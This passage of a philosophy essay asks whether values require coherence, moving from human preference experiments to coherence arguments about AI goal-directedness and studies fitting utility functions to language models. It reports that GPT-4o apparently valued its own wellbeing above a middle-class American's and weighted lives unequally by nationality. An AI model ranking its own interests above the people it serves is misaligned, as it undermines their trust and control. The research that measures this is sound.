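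Stich suggests that when people ascribe beliefs and desires, they assume that the other person is similar to themselves in relevant ways. They fail to understand a mistake only when they can't imagine making it. The donor easily passes this test, since most people can imagine thinking about thirst in one comparison and upkeep in the next. However, the result depends on who applies the test. A creature prone to different mistakes might find the donor baffling, but she would still have her values. Stich's suggestion is a better account of when people are willing to ascribe values than of what it takes to have them.

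### Values that rarely meet

Inconsistencies can last because a person's conflicting attitudes are seldom active together. Cherniak's example is someone who believes that playing the trumpet will make the landlord angry, and who is playing the trumpet. If he has both thoughts in mind, he can hardly fail to conclude that the landlord will be angry, but otherwise he may happily keep playing. Cherniak thinks that people recall different subsets of their beliefs in different situations, and that this also helps explain intransitive preferences.

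David Lewis described an inconsistency in his own beliefs in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He said that his beliefs had been divided into fragments, and that different fragments guided him on different occasions. Each fragment was consistent, and he could use it to find his way around.

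The donor's values could be divided like this. News of a drought might make her think of thirst, and a letter from her old school might remind her of the library. Each concern would have its own memories, feelings and habits, and an observer who knew what she had just read could predict her next gift fairly well. Davidson's warning against dividing the mind too freely applies here, but defenders of fragments can answer it by saying in advance what will activate each one. If the school letter doesn't affect what she gives, there is probably no separate fragment concerned with the library.

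Fragmentation also predicts that when the donor considers all her projects together, she should weigh her concerns against each other and notice the circle. If she notices it and still can't rank the projects, the reason is not that she keeps her values separate.

### Reasonable ambivalence

Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, go further and argue that conflict can be the right response to a situation. They call someone ambivalent if she wants something to be the case, also wants it not to be the case, and judges neither outcome better. A recovering addict who craves a drug but judges it best to abstain is conflicted but not ambivalent. Someone thinking about having a child may be ambivalent. She wants to raise a child and have a family, but also wants to sleep through the night and worries about the life her child would have.

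They argue that it is fitting to want something if it is good in some respect. Having a child is good in some respects, and so is not having one, so it is fitting to want both. Someone who wanted only one would be missing what is good about the other. It can also be reasonable to leave the conflict unresolved. The options might be equally good or impossible to compare, or the person may be unable to tell which is better. Having the child might also change her values so much that she can't say which values to judge by.

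This is also a reply to Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness. Suppose the woman is committed both to her independence and to continuing her family line. Feldman and Hazlett think that if she sided with one commitment, she would betray the other and might spend years feeling alienated from a desire that had once been fully hers. They also think ambivalence need not be uncomfortable.

Feldman and Hazlett make a strong case that someone with perfectly good values can have conflicting desires. Their argument gives much less support to the donor with circular preferences, because she does judge which of each pair is better. They allow that a thing can be both good and bad, but not that it can be both best and not best. So they defend her for wanting both wells and a library, and for being unable to rank them, but not for ranking her options in a circle.

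An ambivalent person can give circular answers if she has to choose. Suppose she can't rank a well, a library and a clinic, and tosses a coin for each pair. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular, so she has a one in four chance of giving one. Forced choices, which researchers also use with language models, can therefore make incomplete preferences look circular.

In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), John Doris connects values with agency without requiring much order or self-knowledge. He holds that a person exercises agency when her actions express her values, even if she hasn't reflected on them or is wrong about why she acted. If the donor sends money because thirst troubles her, she acts as an agent even if she tells her friends she wanted a tax deduction. If she sends it only because the charity used thick, expensive paper, and she would be embarrassed to learn this, her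 gift doesn't express her values in the same way, though one such gift wouldn't show that she has no values.

### Choices that go in a circle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce circular choices. He made five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, so that each step down in prize brought a slightly better chance. Each gamble was on a card that gave the prize in figures but showed the chance only as a slice of a disc. He expected some people to choose in a circle because they would ignore the small difference between neighbouring slices and take the larger prize, but would notice the large difference between the first gamble and the last and take the better chance.

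After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard undergraduates, Tversky picked the eight who had shown signs of this pattern. They chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight had circular preferences, based on their majority choices, and five of those six results were statistically significant by Tversky's test. One student chose the larger prize at least 75 percent of the time at every step from $5.00 down to $4.00, but chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 85 percent of the time.

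In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants whose intelligence scores rose as their emotional stability and social skills fell. Tversky screened 36 students and kept 15. About 31 percent of their triples of choices were circular, while he would have expected about 20 percent from transitive preferences with some random variation. None of the students had noticed the circles. One, when shown his, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but when told the rule Tversky suspected he was using, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

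Whether these students had circular preferences is still in dispute. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrate the problem in *Transitivity of Preferences* with an adviser who meets a student three times a week. Given two places to choose from, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. But she always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, which is a different building each day. Her ranking is transitive on every day, and the circle appears only when the student combines her choices from different days.

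If a person's choices come from a mixture of transitive rankings like this, they must obey a limit:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

Here P(x,y) is the proportion of times she chooses x over y. For the adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, or exactly 1. Another adviser might choose A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C 70 percent of the time. Her majority choices are transitive, but the sum is 1.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce these proportions.

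When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this limit to Tversky's eight students, six exceeded it, but only one by more than chance could easily explain. Iverson and Falmagne had already found in 1985 that only one of the original violations was significant once they corrected Tversky's statistics. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened Illinois undergraduates, and again only one person significantly exceeded the limit. Ranyard and Taylor report in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported Tversky, but later research raised doubts. *Risky decision making* adds that people may make errors as well as change their preferences, which earlier claims of intransitivity had not properly allowed for.

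This is less reassuring about human coherence than it sounds. If the mixture explanation is right, the students avoided inconsistency because their rankings were unstable and could shift from one trial to the next, much as the donor's view of the library shifts from month to month.

More recently, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to argue in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* that many circles are genuine. People usually take longer to choose between options they find nearly equal, and random error matters most in these choices. So if circles were mostly errors, they should usually include a slow choice. In one set of existing data, 54 percent of the circular patterns contained only fast choices, and in another 90 percent did. But fast circles could also come from someone whose preferences are clear and change from moment to moment. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues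 therefore developed a stricter test for circles that, they say, no mixture of transitive rankings and errors could explain, and still found a substantial number. The most frequent came from chains of small trade-offs that people would not accept all at once, much as Tversky had predicted.

Whoever is right about the circles, the students' values look quite ordinary. They liked money and winning, but at least some of them had no settled rate for exchanging one for the other.

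### Prices that disagree with choices

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's choices between bets can conflict with the prices they set for them. One of their bets gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. Another gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. On average the two are worth almost the same. Many people chose the safer bet but asked a higher price for the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

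Lichtenstein and Slovic obtained similar results from gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the effect away in 1979, but it persisted when they paid people according to their answers and controlled for several other explanations.

If a person's price for a bet is the sum she finds exactly as good as the bet, these answers make her preferences circular, because she prefers the safer bet to the riskier one but would rather have the riskier bet's price than the safer bet's. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990 and concluded that intransitive preferences accounted for only about a tenth of the reversals. Mostly, people had set too high a price on the riskier bet, probably because a question about money drew their attention to the $16. The conflict therefore came mainly from asking in two different ways. Reversals can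 also become less common with experience. When Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded against people's reversals in 1990, taking money from them each time, most people stopped reversing after a few rounds.

A defender of the lenient view can say that both answers express the same values and that the question affects how much each value counts. This fits the evidence well, but it also means neither answer alone shows how much the bet is worth to the person.

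### Payments to save birds

The best-known evidence of disproportion comes from a survey published in 1993 by William Desvousges and colleagues. The researchers asked people how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were drowning. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That is 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

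This resembles the donor's flat record, but she knew about both projects, whereas each respondent saw only one number, so nobody in the survey said that 200,000 birds were worth hardly more than 2,000. Someone with no idea how many birds there are might not know whether 2,000 is a lot. The survey gave some context, but it may have made matters worse, because it described the losses as much less than 1 percent of the population, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent. Respondents who thought in percentages might reasonably have considered the loss small in all three versions.

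Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when economists were arguing over whether surveys like this could be used to set the damages that polluters owed. Richard Carson, who defended the surveys, reviewed the wider literature in 1997 and found that in most studies people offered more money to protect more. The increase was often far less than proportional, however, so his review is better evidence against the charge that amounts make no difference than against the charge of disproportion.

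Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade argued in 1999 that the amounts people say they would pay express attitudes rather than economic values. On their account, a respondent pictures a bird soaked in oil, feels upset, and expresses the strength of that feeling in dollars. The picture is much the same however many birds there are. If so, a respondent who answers $80 is saying something like "this is awful and someone should stop it", and hasn't valued any number of birds.

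This reply defends the respondents against the charge that they value birds disproportionately, but only by denying that they valued amounts at all. They may well care about birds. As with the donor, one could find out whether they also care about numbers by letting them choose among all three programmes at someone else's expense. Anyone who saw no reason to prefer saving 200,000 birds would be much harder to excuse.

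### The dilemma from human incoherence

These experiments create a dilemma for anyone who makes coherence a condition of having values. A strict condition would imply that most people have no values, because ordinary people fail it. To count ordinary people as having values, the condition must be weak enough for them to pass or apply only to small parts of their lives.

Interpretationists can accept a weak coherence condition. Davidson thought people could be irrational in places as long as they were rational in most things. This seems true of Tversky's students, who came every week, understood the instructions and preferred better odds when the prizes were the same. But if people can have a few genuinely circular preferences and still have values, Davidson's comparison with measuring length is weaker than he supposed.

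Korsgaard would look at how people react to their mistakes. The student who thought he must have made a mistake somewhere assumed that his choices bore on one another, which a particularistic willer would deny. The rule Tversky described is also general.

Street's test doesn't disqualify the students either, because they didn't know their preferences were circular. The bird survey would be a problem for her only if the respondents themselves aimed to save as many birds as possible.

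So the dilemma refutes strict versions of all these views, but few philosophers hold them. A strict condition is also more plausible if it applies to one valuation at a time. Tversky's students clearly valued some things, but some of them may well have had no settled view of how many cents a slightly better chance was worth, so their choices could not have revealed one. The lenient view is convincing about whether people have values, but much less so about whether those values have exact weights.

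### Orderly answers with an arbitrary start

Valuations can also look coherent when their levels are arbitrary. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price, said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars, and then stated the most they would pay. Those whose numbers were above the median offered between 57 and 107 percent more than the rest, depending on the product. But nearly all the students offered more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one. "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003) takes its title from this combination of orderly relative values and arbitrary levels.

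They found the same with an unpleasant noise. People who had first considered hearing it again for 50 cents then demanded more money than people who had first considered 10 cents, and both groups demanded more for longer noises. One person's prices would seem sensible to an observer, and only comparing people revealed that the experimenters had set the starting point.

Later experimenters found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found little effect on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for lotteries. When Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that most prices are arbitrary. But the original results still show how a person with no price in mind beforehand could give orderly answers, by settling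 on a first answer for whatever reason and keeping later ones consistent with it.

Suppose a new donor has never thought about what a well is worth. On the 17th of the month, a fundraiser takes the number from the date and asks whether she would give $17 for one well. She says yes, then offers $34 for two and $170 for ten. Her offers are transitive and exactly proportional, which makes them far more coherent than the flat donor's $100 and $104. Yet if the fundraiser had called on the 5th, she might have offered $5, $10 and $50. She may well have preferred more wells to fewer before the conversation, but her price of $17 per well came from the fundraiser's question.

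In a 2006 follow-up, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that the question people were asked could affect even whether they gave an experience a positive or negative value. They asked some students whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them. The first group then offered money for the reading, the second demanded it, and both named larger sums for longer readings. Each group's answers were orderly, but the students apparently had no settled view on whether hearing the poetry would be a pleasure or a chore.

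## Whether coherence can be tested without judging what is worth wanting

Anyone who calls a set of choices inconsistent has already decided which options are the same. The donor's choices go in a circle only if the library she turns down for 10 wells is the same option as the library she prefers to 20 wells. Philosophers in Hume's tradition hope to test for consistency without taking a view on what is worth wanting. The economist and philosopher John Broome argued that they can't, because deciding which options are the same requires such a view.

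### Maurice's holiday

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome describes a man called Maurice who is deciding how to spend a holiday. Sightseeing bores Maurice, so he would rather stay home than visit Rome. Mountains frighten him, so he would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly not to. His preferences seem to form a circle:

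home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

Maurice can reply that he is ranking four options. It is restful to stay home when he could have gone to Rome, but cowardly to stay home when he could have gone mountaineering. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out the new ranking, which is transitive:

home (Rome refused) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (mountaineering refused)

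Mamou compares this with an example from Amartya Sen. A guest may take one of two pieces of fruit and leave the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but out of politeness she takes a small apple over a big one. Hardly anyone would call her irrational, because taking the bigger of two apples is rude and taking a big apple instead of an orange isn't.

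Unfortunately, the same defence is available to everyone. Suppose we describe each option partly by what the agent turned down for it. Three options become six, since an agent can choose each of them over either of the others, and each of the six now appears in only one comparison. A circle needs options that appear in two comparisons, so no choices could ever form one. The donor doesn't even need six options. Splitting the library in two is enough:

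library (20 wells refused) ≻ 20 wells ≻ 10 wells ≻ library (10 wells refused)

Broome calls this the emptiness problem. If agents may split options however they like, transitivity rules out nothing. He considers two ways to prevent this. We could count two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any split, but require people to be indifferent between the resulting options unless such a difference exists. Under either rule, whether Maurice's preferences are circular depends on whether cowardice is a reason to prefer one way of staying home to another, so somebody has to judge whether it is.

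A Humean can't accept either rule, because both forbid certain preferences even when they are consistent with a person's other preferences. A moderate Humean requires only consistency, while an extreme Humean allows any pattern of choices. Broome (1993) concludes in *Can a Humean be moderate?* that a moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

### Asking Maurice what he cares about

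James Dreier replied in 1996 that we can ask Maurice whether he cares which option he turned down. If he doesn't, or if he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, they are irrational. If he does, he should be able to rank options that he could never choose between. For example, he can't choose between mountaineering and staying home having turned down only Rome, because by staying home he would be turning down mountaineering too. But he can imagine both outcomes, and according to Dreier his choices are rational if he prefers the second.

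The donor would probably fail this test. If someone asked her whether the library was worth more when she had turned down 20 wells than when she had turned down 10, she would presumably say it was the same library. So Dreier can condemn her and excuse Maurice without deciding whether anyone ought to care about cowardice.

Mamou objects that Dreier asks about the wrong preference. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but in Rome she gets homesick if she knows she could have stayed home. For her, the option that needs splitting is Rome, according to whether she could have stayed home. She may well prefer mountaineering to every version of staying home, in which case she fails Dreier's test even though her choices make sense. Another woman, Alanis, is like Mauricette but happens to pass the test, because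 she enjoys the relief of having avoided a homesick trip. Yet the preference Dreier asks about doesn't explain why she chooses mountaineering over home. Dreier could ask about every possible split, but then people would have to answer a long list of questions about impossible choices before anyone could call them rational.

Mamou himself thinks decision theory takes for granted a description of the options that includes everything the agent finds relevant. He thinks a separate theory should explain which descriptions are legitimate, and that Broome's argument therefore doesn't refute the moderate Humean. Philip Pettit had suggested in 1991 that people want options for their properties. John may want to see a film tonight but not want to disappoint his mother, even though going to the film would disappoint her. Pettit thinks we can only learn which properties matter to John, and so which of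 his options are the same, through ordinary psychological understanding.

These replies show that a person can be inconsistent by her own standards, whatever anyone else thinks of her concerns. But they make inconsistency harder to detect. Dreier accepts that nobody could tell from a person's actual choices alone that she is inconsistent. We also need to know what she cares about, and if she tells us, we need to understand her words, which raises the problem of radical interpretation again. And if the donor insisted that she did care how many wells she had turned down for the library, but could say nothing about why, Dreier could not call her inconsistent.

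### Which preferences an interpreter may attribute

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis compares a basic desire for a long life with a much stranger desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case the desire is for a life lasting an even number of weeks. Someone born on a Tuesday would act the same way with either desire. Lewis thinks an interpreter should attribute the first because its content is more eligible, meaning that it is a better candidate for what someone thinks or wants. He explains eligibility partly by how natural the properties involved are. Being green, for instance, is more natural than being either green and examined before 2030 or blue and not examined by then, because green things resemble one another in a way that things with the second property do not.

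Susan Hurley's *Natural Reasons* (1989) gives values a larger role in determining what is eligible. In a passage Lillehammer quotes, she says that evaluative constraints work at the level of "pro tanto intelligibility, not correctness". An interpreter must be able to see something in favour of what he takes a person to want, but he needn't think she is right to want it overall. Maurice's wish not to be a coward easily meets this condition, even if the interpreter thinks Maurice would be a fool to go mountaineering. A preference for libraries over exactly 20 wells fails it when there is nothing to be said for that preference.

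Hurley's constraint suits these cases better than naturalness does. "Staying home with mountaineering refused" is not obviously a more natural kind of thing than "the library with 20 wells refused". Maurice's split makes sense to us because we know what cowardice is and why people want to avoid it.

If this is right, coherence isn't purely formal. Whether Maurice is coherent depends on whether we can see cowardice as a reason, and an interpreter who had never heard of cowardice might judge him differently than we do. Broome would go further and require that the difference make it *rational* to have a preference. Humeans can resist that, because a preference can be intelligible without being rational or decent. Caligula's wish for more suffering is appalling, but we can understand it well enough to see that his choices serve it. So a Humean can accept Hurley's constraint and still let an agent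 weight its intelligible aims in any way. But she can't say that we could find out whether an agent is coherent before thinking about what it could possibly value.

### A utility function for any behaviour

The emptiness problem reappeared when researchers asked whether advanced machines would pursue goals. Some had argued that a sufficiently capable machine would have coherent preferences and therefore be goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defines goal-directed behavior as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

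Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, replies that the second step doesn't follow, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be the history of everything a machine has observed and done so far, and let π(h) be what it would do next. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h)

U(h, a) = 0 if a is any other action

A utility function can give a machine a score of 1 at every step for doing what it actually does, and less for doing anything else. Under such a function, a robot that only twitches maximises its utility perfectly.

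Shah targets John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent maximises expected utility if its preferences meet certain conditions. Most of these conditions concern gambles, so in a world without chance they require only that the agent rank outcomes transitively. If the outcomes are whole histories, we can always rank the one the agent brought about highest.

This extends Maurice's defence as far as possible, because a history includes everything the machine has turned down, and the machine never reaches the same history twice.

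The theorem was arguably meant to apply to outcomes, such as owning an apple or having more money, rather than to histories. A machine that cares only about how much money it has clearly does badly if it loses money to a money pump, but the requirement of coherence doesn't tell us that the machine cares only about money. There may be other grounds for thinking so. Developers often train machines by scoring the results of what they do, which should weed out machines that keep returning to where they started. The argument then depends on facts about training as well as on the theorem. Grace argues against Shah that coherence still creates some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, which is weaker than claiming that it guarantees such behaviour.

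### Wanting wells or wanting the opposite

Shah's function treats everything a machine does as a success. Allowing for mistakes makes it even harder to infer goals from behaviour, as Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed in 2018. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores its possible actions, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and errors. If π is again what the agent does in each situation, then:

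p(R) = π

An observer sees only the behaviour π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. Any R is provably compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner ignores R and produces π regardless.

Agents with opposite goals can make the same choices. Suppose a donor always picks whichever project has more wells. On one reading, she is rational and her goal, R, is the number of wells, so she picks 20 wells over 10. On the other, her goal is minus R, so 20 wells are worth −20 to her and 10 wells are worth −10. She would prefer the 10, but she is perfectly anti-rational and always picks the option with the lowest score, which is the 20 wells.

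The same trick works for any agent. Let −p be the planner that treats every goal as p would treat its opposite. Then:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Both readings predict the same choice in every situation the donor could face, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. But someone trying to help her get what she wants would dig wells if the first reading is right and fill them in if the second is.

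Mindermann and Armstrong compare their result to Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. They call the missing premises normative assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

The anti-rational reading is fairly easy to dismiss if we can assume that agents tend to do what serves their ends. Davidson requires interpreters to assume this, and Street holds that a person who knowingly disregards the means to an end doesn't value that end. Neither rule depends on whether wells are worth wanting. But we can't identify the donor's end from these rules. Mindermann and Armstrong also consider a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. This is Shah's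 function again, and an agent with this goal is perfectly rational. If we rule out mistakes altogether, we have to treat every slip the donor makes as something she wanted.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't tell us which combination of goal and planner produced the donor's behaviour. They measure the simplicity of a combination by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Any combination that fits the donor's behaviour can be used to compute that behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But "she wants to do whatever she does" takes only a few more lines of code than the behaviour, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The anti-rational reading is nearly as simple as the rational one, because it only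 adds two minus signs.

A sensible account of a human being is probably much longer. It would have to include, for instance, exactly how far an arbitrary starting number shifts the price a person will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolates than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even one person's view of her own values can depend on the order of the questions. So Mindermann and Armstrong think a sensible account contains a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour. They offer this part as a conjecture, based partly on the failure of past attempts to find a simple account.

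Their result also requires a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could have a one-letter name for any explanation we liked. Whoever designs the language has to decide which goals deserve short words, and this is much the same as deciding which are eligible. Familiar goals would be simpler, for example, in a language with short words for relief, money and courage, and only long descriptions for arbitrary lists of actions. We also can't just prefer descriptions with fewer options, because we would then have to call Maurice incoherent along with the donor.

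### Predicting other choices

A more promising test is to fit values to some of an agent's choices and see whether they predict the rest, as researchers now do with language models. Shah's function fails this test because we can't work out what it rewards in a new situation without already knowing what the machine will do there. The test also fails if we treat an option as a different one whenever the agent turned down something different for it. We then couldn't infer from the donor's choice of the library over 20 wells whether she would choose it over a clinic.

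Maurice's distinction does better. If he hates being a coward, he will probably also choose white-water rafting over an evening by the fire, but he won't mind staying home from a museum. We can check this without sharing his concern about courage.

This remedy requires us to see that rafting is like mountaineering, and someone with no idea of cowardice might not. So it also depends on an assumption about what can be wanted, that Maurice's wants follow similarities the observer can recognise. This assumption is easier to defend than the others because we can correct it. If we group Maurice's options wrongly, our predictions will tend to be bad.

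However, some bad explanations also predict well. If we assume that the donor wants fewer wells but always chooses the option she considers worse, we will predict her choices as accurately as if we assume she wants more wells. Successful prediction also doesn't show that a regularity is a value. A donor who always ticks the top box on the form is very predictable, but it would be odd to conclude that she values top boxes.

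### Measuring how much a goal helps

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's predictive test for having goals into a numerical measure. In their simplest example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80 percent of the time.

To find out how strongly the mouse is directed towards cheese, they first give getting the cheese a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. For each level of success that a mouse could have, they then find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This keeps them from assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. They pick the level that best predicts what the mouse does, which here is success 80 percent of the time. Finally, they take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves, and subtract the figure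 for a coin toss:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A mouse that moved at random would score 0, and so would a twitching robot that couldn't affect whether it got the cheese.

But a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. This is sensible if mice tend to go after what they want, but Mindermann and Armstrong say that kind of assumption can't come from behaviour.

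The score also depends on what the goal is allowed to be about. If the goal can be about the agent's own actions, every agent that never acts at random gets the top score, for the same reason that Shah's robot maximises its utility. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing in advance which variables to consider, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They therefore think that scoring a language model on its own output would tell us little. If the researcher leaves out what the agent is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. So the researcher has to assume something about what the agent could want in order to choose the variables.

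An agent's score also depends on how broadly the researcher defines the goal. In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent crossed a windy grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to several, the best possible agent scored lower, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when the method could search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

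Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this problem is general. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or would be content to claim it and eat it later. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we describe its situation. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a system fits a researcher's model of it.

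Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the system would help. In a small experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The programs did no better than guessing. They take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly, though they admit that they may have used the wrong kinds of program. One failure with raw weights is also weak evidence about what researchers could learn by studying a network as it runs.

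Their conclusion seems too strong. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we choose the road, there is a right answer. Similarly, once we choose cheese as the variable, the mouse's score of 0.19 is a fact about the mouse. But we have no general rule for choosing the variables. Observing the mouse in new situations can help. If we replace the cheese with a fresh piece and the mouse loses interest, "it wants the original piece" will predict its behaviour better than "it wants cheese". MacDermott and colleagues likewise suggest that true goals might continue to predict behaviour when circumstances change, whereas spurious ones would not.

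### Detecting disproportion

None of these methods detects a problem with the flat donor, who gives $100 for 10 wells and $104 for 10,000. Her rule is at least as simple as one that makes her gifts grow with the number of wells, and it predicts her next gift to the dollar. If someone else pays and she always picks the larger project, she gets the top score for pursuing relief. She would get the same score if she valued the larger project a thousand times as much as the smaller one instead of 4 percent more, because her choice between two certain outcomes depends only on which one she values more.

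Gambles can reveal the 4 percent, but they only confirm what her weights are. We need separate evidence of what she thinks matters before we can call those weights disproportionate.

Her remark that relief is what matters would be such evidence, if we have understood it correctly. It would also be evidence if she always checked how many people a project would serve, and was dismayed to hear that a well serves 50 people when she had expected 500. If the number of people served matters to her everywhere except in her offers, her offers clash with her other valuations. We could show this without thinking that relief is worth wanting, and could use the same method on someone who collected plaques. But we would be assuming that she is dismayed about the people who go without water, and not, say, about having been misled by the charity. We could test that by telling her about a well that serves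 fewer people than she expected through nobody's fault, though we would have to interpret that reaction too.

If she shows no sign of caring about numbers anywhere, the only remaining objection is external disproportion, which depends on a premise about how much thirst matters.

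## Whether the choices of language models show coherent values

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and developers further train most well-known models to answer questions helpfully. Unlike the donor, a model will answer hundreds of thousands of questions. Each can be asked in a fresh conversation, so the model can't remember its earlier answers and stick to them. Researchers can therefore fit values to some of its choices and check whether those values predict the others. They have found a good deal of consistency in models' choices, but also circular preferences like the donor's.

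### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open models and 5 commercial ones. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10 percent and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer. This was a forced choice, because the model was told to answer only "A" or "B" and could not say that it had no preference. They usually asked each question ten times, also swapping the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

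Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about a sample of them, concentrating on pairs whose order was still unclear. They then assumed that the utility of an outcome varies a little each time the model considers it, around an average μ and with a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

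The function Φ turns the gap between two averages into a probability, which is a half if there is no gap and approaches 1 as the gap grows. Suppose the averages are 1 for a well, 0.5 for a library and 0 for a bench, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose the well over the library 69 percent of the time, the library over the bench equally often, and the well over the bench 84 percent of the time. If the model kept the first two preferences but usually chose the bench over the well, no set of averages would fit all three results. The researchers use a computer to find the averages and variances that best fit the recorded choices, then check them against choices they left out of the fitting.

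The fitted utilities predicted these choices more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues also tested random sets of three outcomes. The largest models' preferences were circular in less than 1 percent of the sets, compared with the 25 percent that coin tosses would produce. They concluded that as models grow, they develop value systems that nobody designed.

As Shah's example of the twitching robot shows, a utility function that merely fits past behaviour means little. These functions also predicted choices that were not used to fit them. But this test is fairly easy, because three outcomes picked at random from such a varied list are rarely close in value, and a crude scale from very bad to very good would predict many of the answers.

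The result also holds in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used to fit them.

Buchanan and Foster point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) that when a model must answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), it picks its answer by the same rule economists use in a standard theory of random utility. So within any one question, a model always behaves as if it had a utility for each answer. To learn whether its values are coherent, researchers have to test whether an outcome keeps the same utility from one question to the next.

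### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika and colleagues also had models choose between different numbers of lives in different countries. For each country they fitted a curve:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for that country. Comparing the curves showed how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about 10 American lives had the same utility as 1 Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives had the same utility as 1 atheist life. GPT-4o also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

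These ratios sound like extreme prejudice, but they depend on how the model responds to numbers as well as on how it responds to nationality. Since ln 1 is zero, setting 10 American lives equal to 1 Japanese life gives:

a ln 10 + b(US) = b(Japan)

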